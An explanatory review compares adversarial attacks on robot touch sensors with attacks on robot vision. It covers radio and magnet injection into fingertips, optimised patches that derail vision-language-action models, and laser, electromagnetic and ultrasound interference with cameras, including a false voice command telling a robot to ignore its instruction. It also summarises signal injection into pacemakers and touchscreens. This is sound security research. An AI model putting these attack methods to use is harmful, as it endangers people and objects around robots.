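# Adversarial attacks on robot touch, and how they differ from attacks on robot vision

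## How robots sense touch and what an adversarial attack is

A tactile sensor is a device on a robot's hand or body that turns contact into an electrical signal or an image. Robots use these sensors to judge how hard they are pressing on an object, whether it is slipping and what it is made of. An adversarial attack on a tactile sensor is a deliberate attempt to falsify its readings or to make the software that interprets them draw the wrong conclusion. Computer scientists have studied adversarial attacks on image recognition for more than a decade, but they turned to touch much later. *Phantom Force* (Kong, Zhang and Chau, 2026) and *GhostTac* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) report falsifying the readings of robot fingers with radio waves. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports doing so with thin magnets hidden on the object to be grasped.

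### From a paper cup to a motor command

A robot hand needs touch readings to adjust its grip as the weight it holds changes. In *Shear-based Grasp Control for Multi-fingered Underactuated Tactile Robotic Hands*, Ford, Li and colleagues (2025) mounted a five-fingered hand on a robot arm, had it grip a paper cup and poured in rice. With the hand's gentle starting grip, the cup began to slip after about 20 g. A constant grip of about 2 newtons (roughly the weight of a 200 g object) deformed the cup while it was empty. Rice pushes outward on the wall, so the cup can withstand a firmer grip as it fills, up to the roughly 9 newtons that permanently crushed these cups. No fixed grip suits both the empty cup and the full one.

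Each fingertip of this hand is a soft dome about 2 cm across with a small camera inside. The inner face of the skin has 217 tiny pins with white tips. When the cup presses on the skin, the pins shift and the camera films them. A small computer shrinks each picture to 240 by 135 pixels and feeds it to a neural network, which returns six numbers: the depth of the contact, the tilt of the surface in two directions, and the force along three axes. One of these forces is the normal force, which presses into the surface, and the other two are shear forces, which drag along it.

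The controller responds to changes in shear. Adding rice to the cup drags it down across the fingertips, which increases the measured shear. The motor then closes the hand further until the shear stops changing. This cycle runs about 60 times a second. Ford and colleagues tested 100, 200 and 300 g of rice, five times each, and the hand never crushed or dropped the cup.

No part of this chain measures force directly. The network learned to estimate force from about 3,000 images per fingertip, which the researchers had paired with readings from a laboratory force gauge. Other tactile sensors work on the same principle. Li, Kroemer and colleagues explain in *A Review of Tactile Information* that the raw output may be a voltage or an image, which a calibration step maps to force. A linear mapping is sometimes accurate enough, but some skin materials respond in such complex ways that only a learned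 model works. Either kind of calibration is valid only while contact is the sole cause of the signal, and radio waves and hidden magnets both break that condition.

*Representing Data in Robotic Tactile Perception* (Albini, Kaboli and colleagues, 2025) divides a tactile sensor into three layers: a soft material that deforms, a set of transducers that register the deformation, and electronics that sample and transmit the result. The soft layer is much the same across designs, which differ mainly in their transducers. The type of transducer largely determines what kind of interference a sensor is vulnerable to.

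### Four kinds of sensor and their data

Piezoresistive sensors contain a material whose electrical resistance falls when something squeezes it. In the usual layout two sets of electrodes cross to form a grid, and each crossing is one taxel, the tactile counterpart of a pixel. Wang and colleagues describe how the electronics read such a grid. A microcontroller applies a voltage $V_{in}$ to one line at a time, and an amplifier on each crossing line produces

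$$V_{out} = -\frac{R_f}{R}\,V_{in},$$

where $R$ is the resistance of the taxel and $R_f$ is a fixed resistor in the amplifier. Harder contact lowers $R$, so the output voltage grows in size. A converter turns the voltage into a number and the microcontroller turns the number into a pressure. Only one line is live at any moment, so the timing of a voltage tells the microcontroller which taxel it came from. The data are a grid of pressures that refreshes with every scan. One robot palm in the study has 8 by 14 taxels, which makes 112 numbers. These sensors are cheap, but their readings drift, and they depend partly on how hard the material was pressed a moment earlier (engineers call this hysteresis).

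Capacitive sensors also produce a grid of pressures. Each taxel is a pair of conductors with a soft layer between them. Pressure narrows the gap, which raises the capacitance, the amount of charge the pair stores at a given voltage. Robot builders have used capacitive arrays to cover large areas such as arms and palms. In *Tactile Robotics*, Luo, Lepora and colleagues (2025) list electromagnetic noise and crosstalk between neighbouring taxels among the known weaknesses of capacitive sensors.

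A magnetic tactile sensor infers force from the movement of a small magnet in soft material. Magnetic field detectors, often Hall-effect chips, sit underneath and measure the field along three axes. The strength of the field falls off with the cube of the distance,

$$B \propto \frac{1}{r^3},$$

so a magnet that moves 1% closer produces a field about 3% stronger, and tiny deformations show up clearly. Pressing straight down mostly changes the vertical part of the field, while dragging sideways mostly changes the horizontal part, which is how the sensor separates normal force from shear. Zhang and colleagues give the usual size as 8 to 16 detectors, so that each reading is a table of three rows and 8 to 16 columns. Over time the readings form a series, and Kong and colleagues cut such a series into short windows before passing it to a program that recognises weights. Luo and colleagues had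 already warned in 2025 that outside magnetic fields can seriously disturb these sensors. They meant stray fields, though, and a stray field differs from one that somebody has designed.

Camera-based tactile sensors, such as the commercial GelSight and DIGIT, film a soft gel from the inside as it deforms. Some read the shape of the contact from changes in shading, others from the movement of markers, as in the paper-cup hand. They produce ordinary images or video, with far more detail than any grid of taxels, but they are bulky, have a limited frame rate and need a lot of computation. Some controllers that use these sensors never compute a force in newtons. *TactileReflex* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts an image of the untouched gel from the current image and uses the overall brightness difference as a proxy for how hard the finger presses.

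These sensor designs have no common data format. Albini and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where the make of the camera hardly matters because every camera produces an image. Researchers often rearrange taxel readings into a "tactile image" so that they can reuse neural networks from vision, and the resulting systems probably have some of the same weaknesses. However, an attack on one type of tactile sensor does not necessarily work on another. For example, a magnet that disrupts a Hall-effect chip does not affect a purely optical, capacitive or resistive sensor.

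### Why a false force leads to a drop or a crush

A grip has to be firm enough to hold and gentle enough not to damage. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, write the lower limit as a balance between friction and weight:

$$\mu F + \tau A = mg.$$

The right side is the object's weight, its mass $m$ times gravity $g$. On the left, $F$ is the grip force, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $A$ is the true area of contact and $\tau$ is the contact's shear strength. For a hard object, the true contact area is tiny and the second term is nearly zero, so a 200 g object with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs a grip of about 4 newtons. Soft objects spread against the finger, which increases $A$, so a lighter grip is enough. The upper limit on grip force is the force at which the object bruises, dents or breaks.

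The robot rarely knows either limit beforehand, because vision gives only a rough idea of weight and friction. Closed-loop grip control therefore adjusts the grip according to the force that the sensor measures. A simple controller tightens the gripper when the force is below a set band, holds it still when the force is inside the band, and loosens it when the force is above. Zhang and colleagues ran such a controller, with a band of 1.3 to 2 newtons, on a robot arm that moved a small carton. The arm began to carry the carton only after five readings in a row inside the band, which takes about a tenth of a second. Without interference, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

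Now suppose that something adds a false force $b$ to every reading. The controller still keeps the reading between its limits $L$ and $U$, but the true force $F$ is the reading minus $b$:

$$L - b \;\le\; F \;\le\; U - b.$$

If the reading is raised, with $b$ at plus 1 newton, the controller settles at a true force between 0.3 and 1 newton, and the carton falls if it needs more than that. If the reading is lowered, with $b$ at minus 1 newton, the gripper keeps closing until the true force is between 2.3 and 3 newtons, which is enough to damage a fragile object. A false force above 2 newtons puts the reading over the band before the fingers have touched anything, so the gripper never closes properly. The carton experiment matched these predictions, as the arm dropped the carton when the reading was raised and damaged it when the reading was lowered. In both cases the controller worked as its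 designers intended. The amount of harm depends on the object, and a steel wrench, for example, would survive the extra newton.

A raised normal-force reading makes the controller loosen its grip, but a raised shear reading often makes it tighten, because a controller that guards against slipping tightens when it detects dragging. Feng and colleagues built such a controller for disposable plastic cups that weigh 3.5 to 5 g and have walls less than a millimetre thick. The force needed to keep these cups from slipping is only slightly less than the force that permanently crushes them. The controller tightens the grip when the gel image shows sliding and relaxes it when the load gets lighter, and a force limit can override both rules. With all three rules active, the cup survived all five trials, but with any one of them missing it survived at most one.

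Feng and colleagues designed their force limit for accidents and make no claim about attackers. It takes its input from the same fingertip images as the other rules, so an attacker who lowered the apparent pressure would also disable it. The effect of a false force also depends on the controller. The paper-cup hand responds to changes in shear, so a constant false shear force would affect it only through the initial jump, whereas a constant false normal force shifts a force-band controller for as long as it lasts.

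### Adversarial perturbations

The formal theory of such attacks comes from image recognition. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone has chosen in order to make a system err. Let $x$ be the input, for instance the pixel values of an image, let $y$ be the correct answer, and let $\theta$ stand for the internal parameters of the model. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large:

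$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Under the condition on the right, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Without some limit, the problem would be trivial, since anyone can make a model err by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to solve this approximately in one step. For small changes the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

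$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x J \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number per pixel, which gives the effect on the loss of making that pixel slightly brighter. To push the sum as high as the limit allows, the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

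This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. In a well-known example, a change too faint for people to notice switches a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a stronger network's to 89.4%. Those changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

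Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the method shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit $\epsilon$ stays the same. The image from one paper-cup fingertip has 32,400 pixels, while a magnetic sensor with 16 detectors delivers 48 numbers. By this argument alone, with equal weights and equal $\epsilon$, an attack would shift the output several hundred times less on the magnetic sensor. An attack there would presumably need large changes to a few numbers.

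Two variations are common. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer $t$ and lowers the loss for that answer, which reverses the sign of the step, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. This form is more useful against a gripper, since the attacker cares whether the force comes out too high or too low. The other variation replaces the single step with many small ones and trims the total change to stay within $\epsilon$. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the one-step method is designed for speed and does not find the smallest change that works, and the repeated version gives better results.

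A broader definition covers all sensors. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) count any alteration to a signal as adversarial if it changes the system's decision, keeps the distortion below a limit, and leaves the signal within the legitimate range. The last condition matters most for touch. The limit on distortion in images mostly approximates what a person would notice, but nobody looks at the raw output of a Hall-effect chip, so a false reading there may be large as long as a real grasp could have produced it.

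The attacker's options depend heavily on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only observe the system's output. Modas and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box. A black-box attacker can compute a perturbation on their own model, and it may work on the victim's because different models often make the same mistake on the same adversarial input. Similarly, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume an attacker who buys and studies the same model of sensor that the victim uses.

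### Where an attacker can step in

An attacker can interfere with the physical scene, with the sensor's circuit or with the digital data.

Attacks on the scene change what the sensor observes without altering the robot. The standard example from vision is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that causes a vision model to make errors when it appears in the camera's view. The pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, so it is harder to design than a perturbation on a stored image.

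Attacks on the circuit are called signal injection. The attacker adds a false signal to the sensor by physical means, without access to its software. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) distinguishes in-band injection, which uses the kind of signal the sensor is designed to receive, from out-of-band injection, which does not. Dazzling a light sensor with a bright lamp is in-band. Out-of-band injection exploits hardware imperfections in the sensor or its connection to the microcontroller, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019). For touch sensors, the main case is electromagnetic interference (EMI). Radio waves or changing fields induce an unwanted voltage in the circuit, which adds to the real signal, and the electronics convert the sum into a pressure reading. The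 attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient or keep the false signal small.

Attacks on the digital data change the numbers after the sensor has recorded them. The gradient sign method applies here in its pure form. Researchers often use these attacks to find weaknesses in models, but they are less convincing as a practical threat. Modas and colleagues point out that someone who can rewrite the data inside a system already has complete access to that system, and they leave such attacks to ordinary computer security.

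The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp. A magnet under a label on a box is part of the scene, like a printed patch, but it acts directly on the field detectors and would do so even without a neural network. A threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, is more helpful than the categories. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who wants to falsify or disable the readings, has studied an identical device, and can get near the robot with a transmitter but cannot touch it. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has brief access to the object and can then leave. The two call for different precautions, because guarding the space around the robot does not protect against a parcel that someone tampered with the day before.

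An attacker can also stop a sensor from giving usable readings, which is called denial of service. Wang and colleagues describe two ways interference can do this. It can garble the messages between sensor and computer until the software locks up, or it can trip a protective circuit that keeps the sensor off until someone restarts the hardware. If a gripper's software records the missing signal as zero force, a force-band controller will keep tightening the grip because the reading is below its lower limit.

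## Attacks on robots that see

Robots that steer by camera share the weaknesses of image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed one of these weaknesses in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they made a network mislabel pictures by changing them in ways that people can hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

### From invisible noise to a printed patch

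The early attacks, including the gradient sign method, assumed that the attacker could feed an image file directly into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier. A large share of the images still fooled it, although the team had done nothing to help the changes survive printing and had not carefully controlled the lighting or angle.

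Each of those changes belonged to one particular picture, which is not much use against a robot whose view changes all the time. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility and designed a sticker that works in any scene. They looked for the patch $p$ that solves

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right].$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. Because the formula averages over many images, locations and transformations, the patch cannot depend on any one background. In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a classifier labelled a tabletop scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster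 worked far less well. They suspect that a classifier that must give one label per image learns to pick the most salient thing in view, and that the patch is more salient than any real object.

A wrong label causes harm only when the robot acts on it. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, attacked an industrial arm that takes a card from a person's hand. A camera above the gripper feeds an object detector, which locates the centre of the card. The arm follows the card, and when the location has stayed the same for two seconds, the gripper closes there. The team put an adversarial patch on the card and optimised it to lower the detector's score for the card and raise its score for the hand. To make the gripper close in the wrong place, the patch has to produce the same wrong location for two seconds.

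In 20 trials with this patch, the gripper clipped the operator's hand 5 times and missed the card every time. A patch with the easier aim of making the detected location wrong succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. However, Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the detector's parameters, the control program's rules and the card, and they admit that the patch is easy to notice. The arm also had built-in limits on speed and force, which protect people from severe harm and do not depend on the camera.

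### Models that turn images into movements

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket" and outputs movements directly, without a separate detector. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 attacks on robots and other agents of this kind, 29 of which start with the cameras or other sensors. The survey stresses that errors can grow over time. Unlike a misread photograph, a wrong movement changes the images the camera captures next. *VLAGuard* (2026) adds that a task can fail even if the model still recognizes the object, since losing the object's exact position is enough to spoil a grasp.

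Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the earliest patch attacks on such models in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They attacked OpenVLA, an open-source model that outputs seven values per step: three for changes in position, three for changes in rotation and one for the gripper. It picks each position and rotation value from 256 bins. Neighbouring bins produce nearly the same movement, so an ordinary attack that only makes the model pick a wrong bin may have no visible effect. The team instead pushed each value towards the far end of its range.

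Taowen Wang and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of tasks. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects they are, Goal varies the instruction within a fixed scene, and Long contains tasks with many steps. Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and up to 100% with an optimised patch. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in about 43% of 100 trials. Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. The researchers suspect that the models had trained on too few robots and camera positions, and so relied on what the arm looks like.

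### A patch designed from the first few frames

In that attack, the attacker had recordings of entire tasks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by a different team (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames of a task that may run for 220 to 520 steps. The attacker uses these frames to design one fixed patch, which then stays in view for the rest of the task. The attacker cannot alter the model or the robot's controller, but the attack is still grey-box because it uses the model's internal attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the instruction is linked to each part of the image.

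The attacker first chooses where to place the patch, using the attention map for the last observed frame to find the small square most strongly linked to the words of the instruction.

The next step is to choose the pattern, for which the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\lambda_1 \sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n} d_{n,t}^{2} \;-\; \lambda_2 \sum_{t=1}^{K} \cos\left(\hat{v}_t, u\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of observed frames and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first sum is about perception. For each noun $n$ in the instruction, $d_{n,t}$ is the distance by which the patch shifts the centre of the model's attention in frame $t$, so that "bowl" no longer points to the bowl. The second sum is about movement. Robot arms normally move in smooth paths, so the attacker extends the observed path in 100 random directions and keeps the direction $u$ that produces the sharpest bend.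 The cosine is largest when $\hat{v}_t$, the direction the model outputs with the patch in view, lines up with $u$.

Both the attention term and the movement term contribute to the attack's success. On tasks from the Long suite, with 30 observed frames, the full attack made the robot fail in 86.6% of episodes. The failure rate fell to 58.5% without the attention term and to 73.0% without the movement term. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates under the full attack.

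| Suite | 10 frames seen | 20 frames | 30 frames | 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 33.4% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| Object | 83.2% | 86.4% | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Goal | 47.0% | 60.2% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Long | 71.0% | 73.8% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

Ten frames are often too few, especially on Spatial, where the movements are short and the robot can correct small deviations before they matter. Beyond 30 frames, the attacker gains little, partly because less of the task is left to disrupt. With 30 frames, the attack also made 82 to 86% of episodes fail on Hume, a VLA with a different design.

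These figures count every failed episode as a success for the attacker, including episodes that would have failed anyway. Subtracting the failure rates that Taowen Wang and colleagues measured for OpenVLA without a patch, which ranged from 12% on Object to 46% on Long, wouldn't reliably correct for this. One of the rival attacks in the 2026 comparison scores only 12% on Long, far below the 46% failure rate without a patch, so the two teams must have run or counted their episodes differently.

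Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested the patch on a real arm. They printed it as an 18 cm square, stood it in the workspace facing the camera, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. With the patch, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%.

In the simulator, the patch appears immediately after the last observed frame. A real attacker would need about 50 seconds of computing on a data-centre chip, and then time to print and place the patch. A short task would be over by then, so the attack seems most realistic against a robot that repeats the same job in the same setting.

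### Patches that carry over to other models

An attacker who cannot look inside the victim's model needs a patch that works on models it was not made for. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents the first study of such patches for VLAs. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a stronger version, which they optimised on a single robot model, FastWAM. They searched for the pattern that most changes the model's internal values just before it outputs a movement, without specifying a particular wrong movement. They then tried the patch on four other models, two VLAs and two world action models, which also predict how the scene will change.

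These four models completed 93 to 99% of the simulated tasks without a patch, 76 to 92% with a random patch of the same size, and 24 to 50% with the optimised patches. The random patch is an important control because any strange square in view can confuse a robot. FastWAM itself dropped from 95.5% to 62.25% with a random patch. The real-arm trials with the bottle and the tiger had no such control, so part of the decline in those trials may not have been due to the pattern. But success fell by 60 and 50 points there, compared with 33 for the random patch on FastWAM, so the pattern probably caused most of the decline.

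The position of the patch matters as much as its pattern. Liu and colleagues laid it flat under the object that the robot had to handle, and one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 49% of its tasks. When they moved the same patch elsewhere on the table, the model completed between 75 and 86%. In tasks with two objects, they put the patch under the second. Only 10 of 300 episodes succeeded, and in 253 of the 290 failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore move the patch to choose which object the robot will mishandle. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot, but their detailed figures come from simulation.

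Most of these patches are conspicuous, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking ones that steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses. In one version, the attacker needs no access to the model's internals and only has to submit images and instructions and observe the resulting actions.

### Phantom Menace: interference with the camera itself

A patch changes the scene but leaves the camera working normally. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies attacks on the sensors themselves, the closest counterpart in vision to injecting signals into touch sensors. The attacker knows nothing about the model and directs light, sound or electromagnetic waves at the robot's cameras and microphones. Unlike a printed patch, this interference can be switched on and off.

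Three of the six camera attacks use light, which cameras are built to receive. A laser can blind the sensor by saturating it, and a projector can add false images to the scene. A flickering laser leaves coloured stripes on the image, because many cameras record a picture row by row and the laser is on for some rows and off for others.

Two attacks use electromagnetic interference, as the radio attacks on touch do, to disturb the link that carries the image from the camera to the processor. If some rows get lost, the processor decodes the following rows with the wrong colours, which produces purple stripes. If the interference corrupts the memory addresses for a frame, the processor stitches parts of different frames together, which the study calls truncation. In the sixth attack, ultrasound shakes the motion sensor that some cameras use for image stabilisation. The camera then corrects for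 movement that never happened, which blurs the picture.

The two microphone attacks target spoken instructions. One drowns them out with noise that people cannot hear. The other adds a false command, in this case to ignore the instruction and stay still.

Lu and colleagues recorded or reconstructed the effect of each attack, added it to simulated images and sounds, and measured how often four VLAs still completed the LIBERO tasks. They then attacked a real arm that had to pick up and place a block, running ten trials of each attack on each model. The table shows results for two of the models, OpenVLA and π0. The simulation results are averages over the four suites, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting.

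| Attack | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, real arm | π0, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 94% | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0% | 53% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 39% | 91% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 6% | 76% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46% | 93% | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2% | 76% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
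| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 61% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Noise on the microphone | 0% | 18% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False voice command | 47% | 78% | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On the real arm, the four models together succeeded in only 12 of 240 trials under the camera attacks, compared with 33 of 40 without interference. Lu and colleagues conclude that the physical results agree well with the simulation. That is roughly true for OpenVLA, but the simulation greatly overestimated π0's success. Under truncation, for example, π0 succeeded in 76% of simulated trials but in none of the ten on the real arm. The real task was different and ten trials is a small sample, but a gap that large suggests that simulations can badly understate the damage from interference.

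The real failures took four forms: a closed gripper opened and dropped its object, the arm collided with something, it grasped the wrong object, or it moved erratically. The interference caused these failures by removing or distorting information the model needed, without a carefully computed pattern. The attacker had only coarse control over the result, such as the number of stripes or where the frame was cut.

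The microphone results also show that a model can sometimes work without one of its inputs. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the simulated Object tasks when the instruction was drowned out, but only 10% of the Goal tasks. Each scene in the Object suite has only one instruction, so the model can infer the task from the picture, whereas the Goal suite uses the same scene with several instructions, so the model can't tell from the picture which one applies.

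### How much larger models help

Larger vision models are harder to fool, but the improvement is gradual. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after the attack. Across the models it followed

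$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters}),$$

in percent. A tenfold larger model therefore cuts attack success by about 13.4 percentage points on average. By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters has an attack success rate of about 34%, and one with a billion parameters about 21%. Tenfold more training data cuts the rate by only 3.2 points.

Even the figure for data is probably too high, because larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data, size accounted for 12.5 points and data for less than half a point. The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to it.

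These attacks were colour shifts, geometric masks, image corruptions and similar changes, and none used gradients to find the model's weak points. The results therefore apply more to crude interference, such as stripes and blur, than to optimised patches. They also concern labels for single images, where errors cannot build up over hundreds of movements.

The robot results suggest that extra inputs can help a good deal even without a larger model. OpenVLA-OFT has the same underlying model as OpenVLA but also takes input from several cameras and the arm's position. Under the strongest truncation attack in simulation, it completed 66% of the tasks, compared with 2% for OpenVLA. But on the real arm, the same attack stopped both models in all ten trials.

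## Phantom Force: radio interference with a magnetic fingertip

Two of the camera attacks in *Phantom Menace* used electromagnetic interference, which security researchers had already tried on microphones, heart implants and phone screens. Kong and colleagues applied it to a magnetic fingertip in *Phantom Force*, a three-page preliminary paper for a security conference in June 2026. The older attacks explain much of how the fingertip attack works, and why disturbing a sensor is easier than controlling it.

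### False signals in microphones and pacemakers

Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, studied sensors whose raw signals amount to a few thousandths of a volt. Digital circuits have a safety margin against interference of that size. A processor that runs on 2 volts reads anything above 1 volt as a one and anything below as a zero, so a few stray millivolts make no difference. An analogue signal has no such margin. The interference adds to the true signal $s(t)$, and the device receives

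$$s'(t) = s(t) + m(t),$$

where $m(t)$ is the attacker's contribution.

A microphone circuit handles frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, whereas its wiring picks up radio waves best at hundreds of millions of cycles a second. The attacker therefore transmits a radio wave whose strength rises and falls with the desired sound, as an AM radio station does. The victim's own amplifier then recovers the sound, because no amplifier is perfect. An ideal one would multiply its input by a constant $A$, but a real one adds a small squared term:

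$$v_{out} = A\,v_{in} + B\,v_{in}^2.$$

If the input is $(1+m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, where $f_c$ is the radio frequency, the squared term includes $B(1+m(t))^2/2$, which does not oscillate at the radio frequency. Filters remove the fast parts but pass this slow one, which the device records as sound. If the radio wave's amplitude never varies, $m$ is zero and only a constant remains. This is roughly how interference becomes a steady false reading in the pressure sensors that Wang and colleagues attacked in *GhostTac*.

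Foo Kune and colleagues injected speech and music into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from 1 to 2 metres away. They also entered a credit card number in a bank's automated phone service by injecting telephone keypad tones into a call. Removing a real signal was harder. When they injected a reading of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven* into a phone call, the person at the other end heard it clearly, but the caller's voice remained in the background. An attacker would need an exact mirror image of a voice to cancel it, so the practical option is to drown it out.

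The team also tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. In open air, interference stopped all four from pacing at distances of about 0.7 to 1.6 metres and made one defibrillator deliver an unnecessary shock. In tests with salt water, which imitates the human body, the attack worked only when the tips of the leads were submerged and the rest of the device was not, and only within 5 cm. Surroundings can evidently affect this kind of attack a great deal.

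### Touchscreens and their threshold

Later attacks targeted phone screens. In *GhostTouch*, Wang, Mitev and colleagues (2022) injected false taps and swipes into nine phone models from up to 4 cm away. They used these to answer a call, unlock a phone with a swipe and enter a password. In *Invisible Finger*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report a range of about 3 cm for a similar attack. An attacker can get this close by hiding the transmitter under a table where the phone lies face down. Wang, Mitev and colleagues cite a survey in which 54% of some 3,200 people often or sometimes put their phones face down.

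A touchscreen detects a finger from a small change in voltage, $V_T$, and Shan and colleagues give the rule for counting this change as a touch:

$$|V_T| \ge V_{th}.$$

On a touchscreen, the interference only has to push the change past the threshold $V_{th}$. In their simulation, an induced voltage of about 0.8 volts was enough, and a somewhat larger one would have registered as the same tap. A tactile sensor has no such threshold. As Wang and colleagues point out, it measures minute variations in force, so interference too weak to register on a touchscreen still shifts the reading. But the size of the false force depends on the size of the interference, so an attacker who wants a particular reading needs much finer control.

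Some attacks on a gripper can do without that control. To make a force-band controller drop something, a crude overshoot is enough.

### The fingertip experiment

Kong and colleagues mounted a commercial Hall-effect fingertip on a robot, pressed calibration weights onto it in a standard way and recorded its readings along three axes. They trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to identify each weight from short windows of these recordings. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether a value exceeds a certain limit, and the trees vote on the answer.

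For the attack, the researchers searched for a radio frequency that visibly disturbed the fingertip, then transmitted a steady tone at that frequency from a probe less than 1 cm away. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the true force | 0.99 (0.0003) | 0.56 (0.44) |
| Amplitude ratio | 1.00 (0.0003) | 9.20 (8.90) |
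| Precision | 0.95 (0.05) | 0 (0) |
| Recall | 0.95 (0.08) | 0 (0) |

Kong and colleagues do not establish where in the sensor radio waves produce the false force. It more likely arises in the wiring or the amplifiers, as the false signals did in the microphones, than from the wave's own magnetic field, which reverses hundreds of millions of times a second and averages out to zero. The chips can measure the field of a static magnet, like the ones that Zhang and colleagues hid on objects, because that field is steady.

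### The size and direction of the false force

The first two measures compare the force that the sensor reports, $F_{measure}$, with the true one, $F_{gt}$. Both forces are vectors with three components, two for shear and one for normal force. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

$$\text{Cos. Sim.} = \frac{F_{gt}\cdot F_{measure}}{\|F_{gt}\|\,\|F_{measure}\|}.$$

It is 1 if the two forces point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The amplitude ratio compares their sizes:

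$$\text{Amp. Rat.} = \frac{\|F_{measure}\|}{\|F_{gt}\|}.$$

Suppose a weight presses straight down with 2 newtons, so the true force is (0, 0, 2), but the sensor reports (3, 0, 4). The reported force is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ newtons, so the amplitude ratio is 2.5. The cosine similarity is $(2 \times 4)/(2 \times 5) = 0.8$, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

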